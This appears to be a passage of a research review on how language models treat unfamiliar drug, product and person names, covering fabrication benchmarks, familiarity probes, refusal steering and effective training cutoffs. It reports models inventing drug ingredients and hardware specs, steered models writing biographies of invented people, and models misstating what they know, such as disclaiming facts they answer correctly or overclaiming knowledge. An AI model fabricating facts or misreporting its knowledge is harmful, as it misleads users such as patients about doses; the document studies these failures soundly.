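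A model that answers questions about a drug well under one name may do worse when the questions use another. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024) swapped brand and generic names in medical exam questions and found that models did worse after the change. One possible reason is that the original questions were in the models' training data. If so, their earlier scores partly reflected memorized wording.

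In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) tested brand names more directly. They had each of four leading commercial models turn photographs of 200 handwritten prescriptions from clinics in India into structured records. All the required information was on the page except the active ingredient, which the models had to work out from their own knowledge because doctors there usually write only the brand. The models had no search tool and processed each prescription three times.

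Over those 600 runs, GPT-5.6 made 600 fabrications about medicines, Claude Opus 5 made 549, Gemini 3.1 Pro 530 and Muse Spark 1.2 446. The counts include both drugs that weren't on the prescription and wrong ingredients for drugs that were. Somil and colleagues don't publish the split but report that wrong ingredients were more common. They accepted other names for the same substance but counted a different drug from the same class as a fabrication.

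The researchers attribute most of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of medicines. Some may come from the handwriting, since a model that misreads a brand name will probably also give the wrong ingredient, and the researchers didn't run a typed version for comparison. Still, these models were much stronger than the ones in Mo's scoring exercise, and they guessed at ingredients even though a blank would have counted as a miss rather than a fabrication.

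Models can also take a name for a drug because of where it appears. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models could spot fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues' summary, models mistook the names of Pokémon, the creatures in a Japanese game series, for real drugs when they appeared in medication lists. Few of these names look like drug names, so the lists probably caused the mistake. Meditron3's acceptance of dimiglimto in questions about treatment is a similar case. An unfamiliar name's presence in a hospital's medication list is therefore a poor reason for an assistant to assume that it is a medicine.

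### Processors, graphics cards and phones

No outside body controls the model numbers of electronic products. A buyer may learn from a number who makes a device and roughly where it stands in a range, but the manufacturer can change the scheme at any time.

In 2023, the journalist Avram Piltch asked chatbots to compare computer parts that did not exist yet. He made up the names by continuing the manufacturers' numbering and described the results in Tom's Hardware's *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti*. Google's Bard recommended the RTX 5090 Ti graphics card over the Radeon 9900 XT and gave prices of $2,499 and $1,999. It also said the Radeon, an AMD card, had 16,384 CUDA cores. Only Nvidia cards have CUDA cores, and 16,384 is the number in the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best card at the time.

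Piltch also asked about two processors, Intel's Core i9-15900K and AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D. Bard made up specifications for the AMD chip that were worse than those of the existing 7950X3D. Microsoft's Bing Chat gave figures that seemed to match the current chips, the i9-13900K and the 7950X3D, and cited an article comparing those two. It had apparently found the nearest real products and changed the names.

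Only one of these four names was soon used for a real product, the Ryzen 9 9950X3D, which AMD released in March 2025. Intel abandoned its numbering after the 14900K and named its next top desktop processor the Core Ultra 9 285K. AMD also changed its naming scheme for graphics cards, and its leading card of 2025 was the Radeon RX 9070 XT. Nvidia launched an RTX 5090 in January 2025, but no Ti version alongside it. Extending a series of model numbers therefore did not reliably predict even the names of new products.

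The real 9950X3D has 128 megabytes of level 3 cache, a top speed of 5.7 gigahertz and support for PCIe 5.0, all unchanged from the 7950X3D. Bing's figures for these, taken from the older chip, were therefore right, while Bard's were all wrong. However, the new chip's rated power rose from 120 to 170 watts, which matters to anyone choosing a cooler. In 2023, nobody outside AMD could have known which of the old figures would still apply.

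The chatbots did better with phones and films. Bard usually replied that the iPhone 18 and Galaxy S27 were not out yet, though it added a table of "rumored specs". All the chatbots correctly said that *Star Wars* Episode 11 didn't exist. Piltch took this as a sign that the models had information on the latest phones and films, probably because far more people write about them than about processors. But Bing treated both phones as real, and Google's experimental AI search repeated details from websites that had already published pages about an iPhone 18.

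ChatGPT, whose knowledge then ended in September 2021, avoided the problem by saying that its training had ended in 2021 and didn't include these products. That answer would have suited a processor that went on sale in 2022 equally well.

An assistant with training data from 2023 could have told a buyer in 2025 that the name Ryzen 9 9950X3D fits AMD's range of processors with extra cache, and that the number suggests a successor to the 7950X3D. The buyer would need AMD's specifications for the cache size, power rating and price.

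## Whether models carry an internal signal of familiarity

An assistant that describes the Ryzen 9 9950X3D as a likely successor to a chip from its training data must process the new name differently from the older one. Researchers have found such a difference in the activations of nearly every model they have examined. They disagree about what it measures and how much the model's answers depend on it.

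### How to build a probe

The procedure starts with choosing names. For his study of four Polish models, for example, Brzezinka collected 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four categories, which were athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The invented names followed Polish word patterns, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz" for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. He also kept them about as long as the famous names so that length alone wouldn't distinguish them.

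He then put each name into a short question, such as "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." He ran the model on the question once and saved the activations at the question's last token, before the model began to answer. Activations at the last token of the name would have separated the groups slightly better, but that is where an odd string of letters affects them most, whether or not the name is familiar to the model.

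The next step is to fit a classifier. Most researchers use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation list *h* by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until known names score near 1 and invented names near 0. In the largest Polish model, *h* contains 4,096 numbers, but each comparison had only 84 names, so a probe could memorise them. Brzezinka therefore trained the probe on four fifths of the names, scored the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth, so that he scored every name with a probe that hadn't trained on it.

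He reported the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. For example, if three known names score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three invented ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the known name scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a developer can't work out from even a perfect value which score should trigger a hedge.

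Brzezinka's probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on famous and invented names in all four models. Some of that could have been luck, because he reported the best of dozens of layers. To check, he shuffled the labels and repeated the whole search a thousand times. One shuffled search in twenty reached about 0.72 to 0.74, so a score of 0.70 from so few names would have been very weak evidence of a signal.

Brzezinka's measure of how widely activity spreads needs no training. It estimates the effective number of active units in a layer as 1 / Σ*p*², where *p* is each unit's share of the layer's total activity. If four units are equally active and the rest are silent, each share is 1/4 and the result is 4. Activity was more concentrated for famous names than for invented ones. The better of this measure and a related one separated the two at 0.95 to 1.00, depending on the model and type of name.

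### From predicting accuracy to changing refusals

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, asked whether the way a model processes a name predicts how well it will answer questions about it. They gave models the phrase "This document describes", followed by a name, and averaged the activations from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. Their probe predicted the share of questions about each entity that the model would answer correctly, rather than sorting names into known and unknown.

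The study used 3,472 entities with about five questions each. On entities the probe hadn't trained on, its predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Views of an entity's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. The probe's predicted score was also lower for entities where a model hedged on more of the questions.

Gottesman and Geva then trained Llama 2, a Meta model, on Wikipedia articles about some of the entities. The scores of those entities rose, while the scores of the others tended to fall. The spelling of the names hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that such a probe responds to what a model has learned.

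Later in 2024, Ferrando and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, which don't need labelled names. Such a network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *a* is that feature's strength. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B that has a dictionary of 32,768 features and represents each activation with 50 of them. Researchers can amplify a feature by adding more of its direction to the activation while the model runs.

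Ferrando and colleagues applied this to about 35,000 players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they calculated the difference between how often it fired on known and unknown entities. They looked for features whose difference was consistent across all four types of name, and found the best ones in the middle layers.

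Amplifying the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer more often. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write anything in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Amplifying the "known" feature made the model state facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist and whom it had otherwise declined to discuss.

Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some of them normally attend to a name and retrieve facts about it. When the "unknown" feature was amplified, these heads attended less to the name, so the feature seems to hinder the retrieval of facts as well as encourage refusal. However, the amplification was about twice the size of the activation itself, which fits Che and Li's finding that the feature explains only a small part of abstention within its normal range.

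Gemma also did poorly when Ferrando and colleagues asked it directly whether it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" on questions like "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", even for names it knew nothing about. Amplifying the features changed this only slightly. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant's description of its own knowledge will reflect a signal in its activations.

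### How half-recognising a name can lead to fabrication

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determines whether the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. According to Kazei's summary of their work, the model declines to answer by default. When it recognises an entity, its recognition features suppress the "can't answer" pathway and it answers. If this happens even though the model lacks the facts it needs, it fabricates an answer.

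A half-recognised name could therefore be more dangerous than a strange one. The familiar ending -cillin might be enough to stop a model from refusing a question about dimicillin. The model has no dose to retrieve, so it would produce the most probable text, such as another penicillin's dose. This is conjecture for drug names, though OLMo's use of affixes in its early and middle layers suggests where the misleading recognition could come from.

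Not every model abstains by default. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and facts from after its training cutoff. The model refused 147 times, always on post-cutoff questions, nearly all of which mentioned a year. It got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and didn't refuse any of them. This model seems to answer by default and to refuse when there is a sign that the question is recent. Such a model would probably answer a question about an old, rare drug rather than refuse.

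Kazei thinks the default depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it didn't answer correctly. Meta's report on the Llama 3 models describes a training stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, though Gemma 2's training included the examples of refusals mentioned earlier.

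Kazei also tested how much of a reply a refusal signal controls. He took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed the model's activations towards refusal just before it began to answer. With a strong enough push, 97% to 100% of the replies opened with refusal wording, such as "As of", but only 30% turned into real refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. If the same happened with a question about a drug's dose, the user would get a disclaimer followed by an invented dose.

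### Familiar names with wrong facts

A model may recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Brzezinka asked each Polish model about 42 famous athletes, five times each, and counted an athlete as correct only if all five answers were fully accurate. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, got none right. The models with 4.5, 7 and 11 billion weights got 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard that allowed omissions but not invented achievements, the four models got 6, 16, 24 and 33, from smallest to largest.

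All four models separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, so even a model that couldn't reliably describe a single athlete had a signal of familiarity. The small models often identified the person correctly and then added false honours, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The strict counts somewhat understate how often the models were right, because a length limit cut off some answers and the grader could mark these as wrong.

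Brzezinka then looked for a signal separating correct from incorrect answers about the famous athletes. One probe on the largest model reached 0.929, but several others did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. Because the test covered only 42 athletes, he regards the best result as suggestive. His familiarity measure could detect that a model is unfamiliar with Roman Lewandowicz, but not that it is about to credit Robert Lewandowski with a title he didn't win.

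*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found a similar split in three Qwen2.5 models. Probes for whether a question was answerable scored 0.97 to 0.99 at every depth tested. Probes for whether the model would answer correctly scored only 0.58 to 0.59 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.79 to 0.86 in the 14-billion-parameter one. A probe trained only on correctly answered and unanswerable questions grouped wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones.

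In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that may carry some of the missing information. It was stronger before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. It also activated on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The signal is too weak to rely on for a dose, so an assistant can't treat a familiar drug name like ampicillin as proof that its answer is right.

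### Popularity, and pushing the signal either way

Brzezinka's other study, also from July 2026, used a scale of fame instead of a contrast between famous and invented names. He selected 1,200 real Polish people and cities from ten bands of Polish Wikipedia readership and added 240 invented names. He tested twelve models from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which are adapted to Polish, and the more general Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

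The rank correlation between the probe's scores for real names and their readership, where 1 means identical order, averaged 0.35 to 0.57 for the Bielik models and 0.28 to 0.36 for the PLLuM models. No Gemma or Qwen model averaged above 0.11. Size didn't explain the difference, since the average rose only from 0.08 for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights to 0.11 for Qwen3 with 14 billion.

Two PLLuM models allow a before-and-after comparison, because their developers built them by training existing models on more Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The architecture and the division of words into tokens stayed the same, so the additional Polish text probably caused the increase. Like Gottesman and Geva's experiment with Wikipedia articles, this suggests that exposure matters.

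Accuracy also rose with popularity. Bielik-11B was right in 6% of its answers about the least-read names and 68% of its answers about the most-read ones. Qwen3-14B reached only 16% on the most-read names.

Brzezinka tested whether familiarity can control refusal in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the twelve models that declined to answer. Using the athletes from his first study, he took the model's average activation at layer 30 for famous athletes and subtracted its average for obscure and invented ones. This gave him a direction pointing towards "familiar", and he added or subtracted different amounts of it while the model answered.

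Without intervention, the model refused 24% of questions about famous athletes. With a strong push towards "unfamiliar", it refused all of them. For obscure and invented athletes, a push towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to zero. The model then wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about, including invented ones. Pushes of the same strength in random directions never produced a refusal and garbled the text instead.

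This shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that it normally does. Brzezinka applied the push at every token, to one model and one type of name, and tested it on the same athletes he had used to calculate the direction. There is some evidence from the unaltered model, which had refused questions about seven of the famous athletes, mostly those with low familiarity scores. The scores separated those seven from the other famous athletes at 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, however, familiarity hardly predicted which ones the model would refuse to answer questions about.

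### What else a probe might be reading

A probe uses any difference that separates its two groups of names, even one unrelated to knowledge. Its success could also be explained by the form of the names, the rarity of their tokens or the wording of the question.

Brzezinka measured how well spelling alone separates real names from invented ones by training classifiers on the letters, without a language model. The best scored 0.786. His probes scored 0.859 to 0.934 on the largest model of each family, so they picked up something beyond spelling, but spelling could account for much of their success. Spelling is less likely to explain why his first study separated famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, though he didn't control for how common the parts of each name were.

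The results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 suggest another reason for doubt. Their probes separated real names from invented ones well, but the probes' scores hardly rose with a name's popularity. Brzezinka had trained them to tell popular names from invented ones, so they could have succeeded just by learning what his invented names looked like. Such a probe might fail on drugs, since neither a real new penicillin nor dimicillin would look invented.

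Token rarity seems to explain less. Ferrando and colleagues checked whether their features merely fired on low-probability tokens. In a large sample of web text, the correlation between the "unknown" feature's activation and the token's probability was between 0 and 0.05 in three models. The feature fired on tokens that were somewhat less probable than average, but predictability alone can't explain when it fires.

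The wording of the question can also mislead a probe, and it accounted for much of the apparent difference between people and places in Brzezinka's first study. In that study, he asked "what is" about cities and "who is" about people, and a probe trained on cities in the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.637 on athletes. When he later asked about cities and writers in the same words, probes trained on writers separated real from invented cities almost perfectly in all four models.

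Kazei therefore compares every probe with classifiers that use only the text of the question. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B identified post-cutoff questions with 98.2% accuracy, but text classifiers reached 94.0% to 95.2%, largely because the questions mentioned years. The probe's high accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that the model has an internal signal of where its knowledge ends. Activations were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or fabricate. On that task, Kazei's probe beat the best text classifier by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was only 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

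*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a task that depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. For a Qwen model, knowing only which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.983. Adding activations to a detector that already used the model's output improved its AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. A probe's high score on its own can therefore be poor evidence of how much the activations add. The activations may still contain useful information, since the detector had little room to improve.

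### Names that are really new

None of these probe studies tested real drugs or products released after a model's cutoff. Ferrando and colleagues came closest, with a test of 283 new songs. Besides the two models described earlier, they tried Gemma 2 9B, where the "unknown" feature fired on 55% of the songs and the "known" feature on 22%. The 9B model was therefore more likely than the smaller 2B version to treat a new title as known. Song titles often consist of ordinary words and may repeat older titles, so results for coined drug names could be quite different.

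Kazei's 488 post-cutoff questions don't fill the gap. They cover science, history, culture and cinema, and nearly all contain a year, whereas a user who asks for the dose of dimicillin gives no date. Brzezinka recommends testing post-cutoff names as a follow-up. Because these names are real, the test would show whether his probes depend on the artificial look of invented names.

Comparing an older model with a newer one wouldn't isolate the effect of having seen a name in training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well 36 models, with cutoffs from October 2023 to March 2026, recognised groups of people who became known at different times. Newer models recognised every group better, including one with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose name was in training data long before any of these cutoffs. Some of the improvement therefore came from greater capability or willingness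 to answer. A name's presence in the training data also didn't guarantee that a model recognised it.

A fairer test for drugs would use a single model and compare three groups of names with the same endings: drugs approved before its cutoff, drugs first named after it, and invented ones. If the probe measures exposure, it should score the last two groups about equally low. If new drugs score close to old ones, the probe is probably responding to the ending. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on a range of models, because apart from Anthropic's work on Claude, the studies of familiarity described here used open models with at most 14 billion weights.

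### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Some researchers make the stronger claim that models store facts in their activations that don't come out in their answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a measurable definition of this hidden knowledge. It pairs each right answer to a question with each wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which a scoring method rates the right answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if scores from its activations do better on this measure than any scores from its output.

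When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Google's Gemma 2 9B confused it with BMW's B58 engine. The researchers paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Gemma was more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong one in three pairs. When asked whether each answer was correct, it was more likely to say "True" for the right one in five pairs. A probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

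Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with up to 1,000 different answers to each. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe scored 40% higher on average than the best output method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe put the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

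*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports the claim for numbers. It used simple linear models to estimate economic statistics from a language model's activations. With a few dozen labelled examples, the linear models often did better than the language model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported even larger gaps on multiple-choice tests. They used 50 labelled questions to calculate the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers, then chose the answer whose activations lay furthest in that direction. This beat choosing the answer the model assigned the highest probability by up to 32 percentage points on two factual tests, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

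The size of the gap depends heavily on which of the model's outputs are used for comparison. Armstrong and colleagues compared their method with the probability of each answer, and only their method learned from labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that asking a model whether an answer was true always worked better than using the answer's probability. Llama's gap was so small mainly because they asked it this question. When *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* added activations to a combination of output signals on multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by only 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama.

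Armstrong and colleagues also found that a direction learned from science questions helped with similar factual questions but failed on TruthfulQA. They interpret this as evidence that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. A simpler possibility is that each direction partly captures how a particular test words its right answers. Their method detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for answer probability.

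The dispute matters little for a drug first named after the cutoff, because no probe can recover a dose that never appeared in training. It matters more for old, rare drugs, where the model might have learned the dose but be unable to produce it. Even then, the method in *Inside-Out* needs candidate answers to choose from. When the probe chose among answers the models had generated themselves, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

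*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examined a similar failure, in which a model recognises a word but can't produce it without a hint such as the first letter. Neither the model's own reports nor signals computed from the model reliably showed whether it had learned a word it couldn't produce. An assistant that can't recall a dose may therefore be unable to tell whether another attempt would help.

### Reading the question or the finished answer

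Other detectors wait until the model has answered. The best known of them, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here, *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all five answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split three to two, it is 0.67, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. A model that invents a dose may give 250 milligrams once and 500 the next time. But if it always gives the dose of the same related drug, semantic entropy won't reveal the mistake.

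Brzezinka compared his probe with this method on 320 names from his popularity study. The table gives AUROC for separating real names from invented ones, and for separating real names the model usually described correctly from those it usually got wrong.

| Model | Probe, real or invented | Semantic entropy, real or invented | Probe, right or wrong | Semantic entropy, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
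| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.477 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |

The probe was clearly better at recognising invented names, but semantic entropy predicted errors more consistently. Gemma's score of 0.409 is misleading because Gemma mostly refused to answer about unfamiliar names, and the grader usually counted refusals as correct. Qwen's score of 0.914 is uncertain because it was usually right about only 7 of the 240 real names.

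Brzezinka also tested three detectors that examine activations from the finished answer. His probe was better than all three at spotting invented names, but he had to rebuild the detectors from their published descriptions and changed some details. He then used each method to decide which questions a model should answer, starting with those the method rated safest. Averaged over the four models, semantic entropy and the three detectors each led to fewer errors than the probe did. Most of their advantage came from Gemma, where the scoring of refusals again distorts the comparison.

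Semantic entropy also takes more computation, because it needs several full answers and another model to group them. The probe's single pass would be enough to decide to send a question about dimicillin to a search engine, as Brzezinka suggests. The probe would be much less useful for a question about ampicillin, because the name is familiar and any mistake would be in the dose.

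## Whether models know where their knowledge ends in time

When neither a drug's name nor the model's activations show that the drug is new, a developer can still use dates. The assistant then needs its own effective cutoff, today's date and the date the drug appeared. If the drug appeared between the cutoff and today, the assistant should expect to know nothing about it.

A developer can measure the model's effective cutoff and put today's date in the prompt. But the date the drug came out is usually missing, and without it, the cutoff and today's date give only a rough idea of how many real drugs the model has missed.

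### How many new drugs a model misses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the approval date of every novel drug, meaning one never before approved or marketed in the United States. Its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 35 approvals from April to September 2026, so a model whose knowledge ended in March 2026 was missing 35 drugs six months later. *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* lists 39 from April to December 2025. With the 45 from January to September 2026, that makes 84 approvals in eighteen months.

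The gap can begin before anyone uses a model. The FDA approved 26 novel drugs between GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff and its launch.

These counts leave out new brand names for old drugs and medicines sold only in other countries, so a model will miss more names than that. But drugs usually appear in print before approval. The FDA approved the weight-loss pill Foundayo on April 1, 2026, but researchers had published trials of its active ingredient, orforglipron, years earlier. Tebipenem pivoxil, an antibiotic that the FDA approved as Utebzi in June 2026, had been on sale in Japan since 2009. A model with a 2025 cutoff may know a good deal about tebipenem pivoxil but nothing about "Utebzi", the name an American patient would probably type.

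### Measuring an effective cutoff

The idea of an effective cutoff comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles in a separate version for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version, they measured a model's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*)

Here, *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A model predicts text best when it has trained on that text or very similar text, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

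The method worked well on models such as GPT-J and Pythia. Their training data included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, weighted to count three times, and their perplexity was lowest on versions of Wikipedia from that month. The RedPajama models were trained on a complete copy from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

The cause was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for most language models. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 contains many old copies of Wikipedia pages, some from as early as 2016. Developers' software for removing duplicates missed copies that differed only in details such as footnote numbers. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.

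The effective cutoff matters most for facts that change. If a regulator halves the recommended dose of an old drug, pages with the old dose may outnumber the corrected ones for years. A new drug has no older pages, so a model with an effective Wikipedia cutoff in 2019 could still have learned a drug name from 2022. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so it is unsuitable for many commercial models.

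A test that only asks questions avoids this restriction. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions for *LLMLagBench*, covering news from 2021 to 2025 with roughly seven questions for each week. A typical question asks when an actor died. They rejected questions whose answers a model could work out in advance, such as the date of a religious holiday. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know", and another model scored the response from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer.

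To find the cutoff, they put the scores in order of date and looked for sudden drops with an algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time). It divides the series into segments so as to minimise a total cost. In a common form, the cost is

Σ (score − segment average)² + β × number of breaks

Suppose six consecutive scores are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Treated as one segment, they average 1, and the squared differences from that average add up to 6. With a break after the third score, every score equals its segment's average, so the squared differences add up to 0 and only the penalty β remains. The algorithm adds the break if β is less than 6. The penalty keeps it from adding a break at every stray wrong answer.

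The researchers compared these measured dates with the ones developers publish and the ones models give when asked. The table shows the last drop in each model's scores.

| Model | Stated by developer | Given by the model | Last measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | January 2025 |
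| gpt-oss-120b | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | January 2025 |

Many models also had an earlier, smaller drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models went through several training phases with different end dates. That may be true of some, but eleven models from nine developers show a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. A change in the questions or in what was available on the web seems a likelier explanation than nine companies ending a training phase at the same time.

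Refusals also complicate the measurement. A developer may train a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, and its scores will drop at that date even if it learned about later events. After the last drop in its scores, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions, while the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% and answered the rest, mostly wrongly. These rates probably overstate how often the models that declined would do so for unfamiliar drugs, because many of the questions contain a date and a drug name alone doesn't.

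### Why the last months are thin and models guess too early

If people write the same amount about a drug in each of the first 24 months after its approval, a drug approved two months before the training data ends will have a twelfth as much coverage as one approved two years before. Web archives add to the imbalance, because much of the text in a new snapshot is old.

The FDA approved 19 novel drugs from February to July 2025, after Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliable knowledge ends but before its training data does. The training data covers this period thinly, so the model may have learned about some of these drugs and not others.

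A model that judges its cutoff from what it has learned will therefore tend to place it too early, because its knowledge thins out before its training data ends. The self-reports that Pęzik and colleagues collected broadly fit this pattern. Of the 34 models with a measurable drop, about 20 gave a date before their last drop, and nine gave a later date.

A shortage of data can't explain the largest errors, though. Eight models from five developers gave a cutoff date in 2021 at least once, although their measured knowledge extended into 2023 or 2024. ChatGPT's original cutoff was September 2021, and the models probably learned to repeat that date from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online. If so, the cutoff a model states partly reflects an older chatbot's cutoff rather than its own.

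The Llama 3 models made the opposite error. They gave December 2023 as their cutoff, as Meta does, but their scores dropped months before that. For at least some of these models, Meta's software puts that date in hidden text before each conversation, so they may have just repeated it.

If a developer has to be wrong about a model's training cutoff, a date that is too early is safer for someone with a real prescription, because it leads the model to hedge needlessly rather than wrongly deny that the drug exists.

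### What models claim to know about dated facts

A model can be wrong about its cutoff date and still recognise, question by question, what it doesn't know. This matters to people who test whether models can forecast markets, because a model that has already learned last year's share prices isn't forecasting them. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a test for this, FinDendro, in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

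Each fact appears in three tasks. In the first, the model chooses between four values, for example 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8% for inflation in June 2023. In the second, each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission that it is a guess. The researchers worded this task in two ways, as recalling a value and as predicting one. The third task repeats the prediction version but tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023, the day before the month begins.

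Many figures barely change from month to month, so a model could often answer correctly by repeating the previous month's. To limit lucky answers, Qian and colleagues measured knowledge only on the 1,007 numerical facts where that strategy fails. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they also calculated accuracy separately for increases, cuts and unchanged months, and averaged the three. With both controls, a model that guesses scores about 27%.

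| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

By this measure, GPT-5 knew twice as much as it claimed. In one case, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51. The two small Qwen models overstated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while scoring not far above chance.

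The gap for GPT-5 somewhat overstates the problem. The accuracy figure covers only the 1,340 facts that passed the controls, while the share of claims covers all 2,226. Choosing a price from four options is also easier than recalling it, and someone who picks $55.51 because it looks right can honestly say they don't know the price. Still, within the period it knew about, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the facts that passed the controls and got 75% of those right, so a disclaimer there was poor evidence that it lacked the answer.

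The researchers also looked for the date at which each model's knowledge ran out. They took the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020. A model that scored 67% for those years would have a threshold of 47%. For claims, they used a similar rule, with the threshold at half the earlier rate.

GPT-5's knowledge and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims of knowledge continued until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. That gap hardly changed with a lower threshold, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so small gaps are unreliable.

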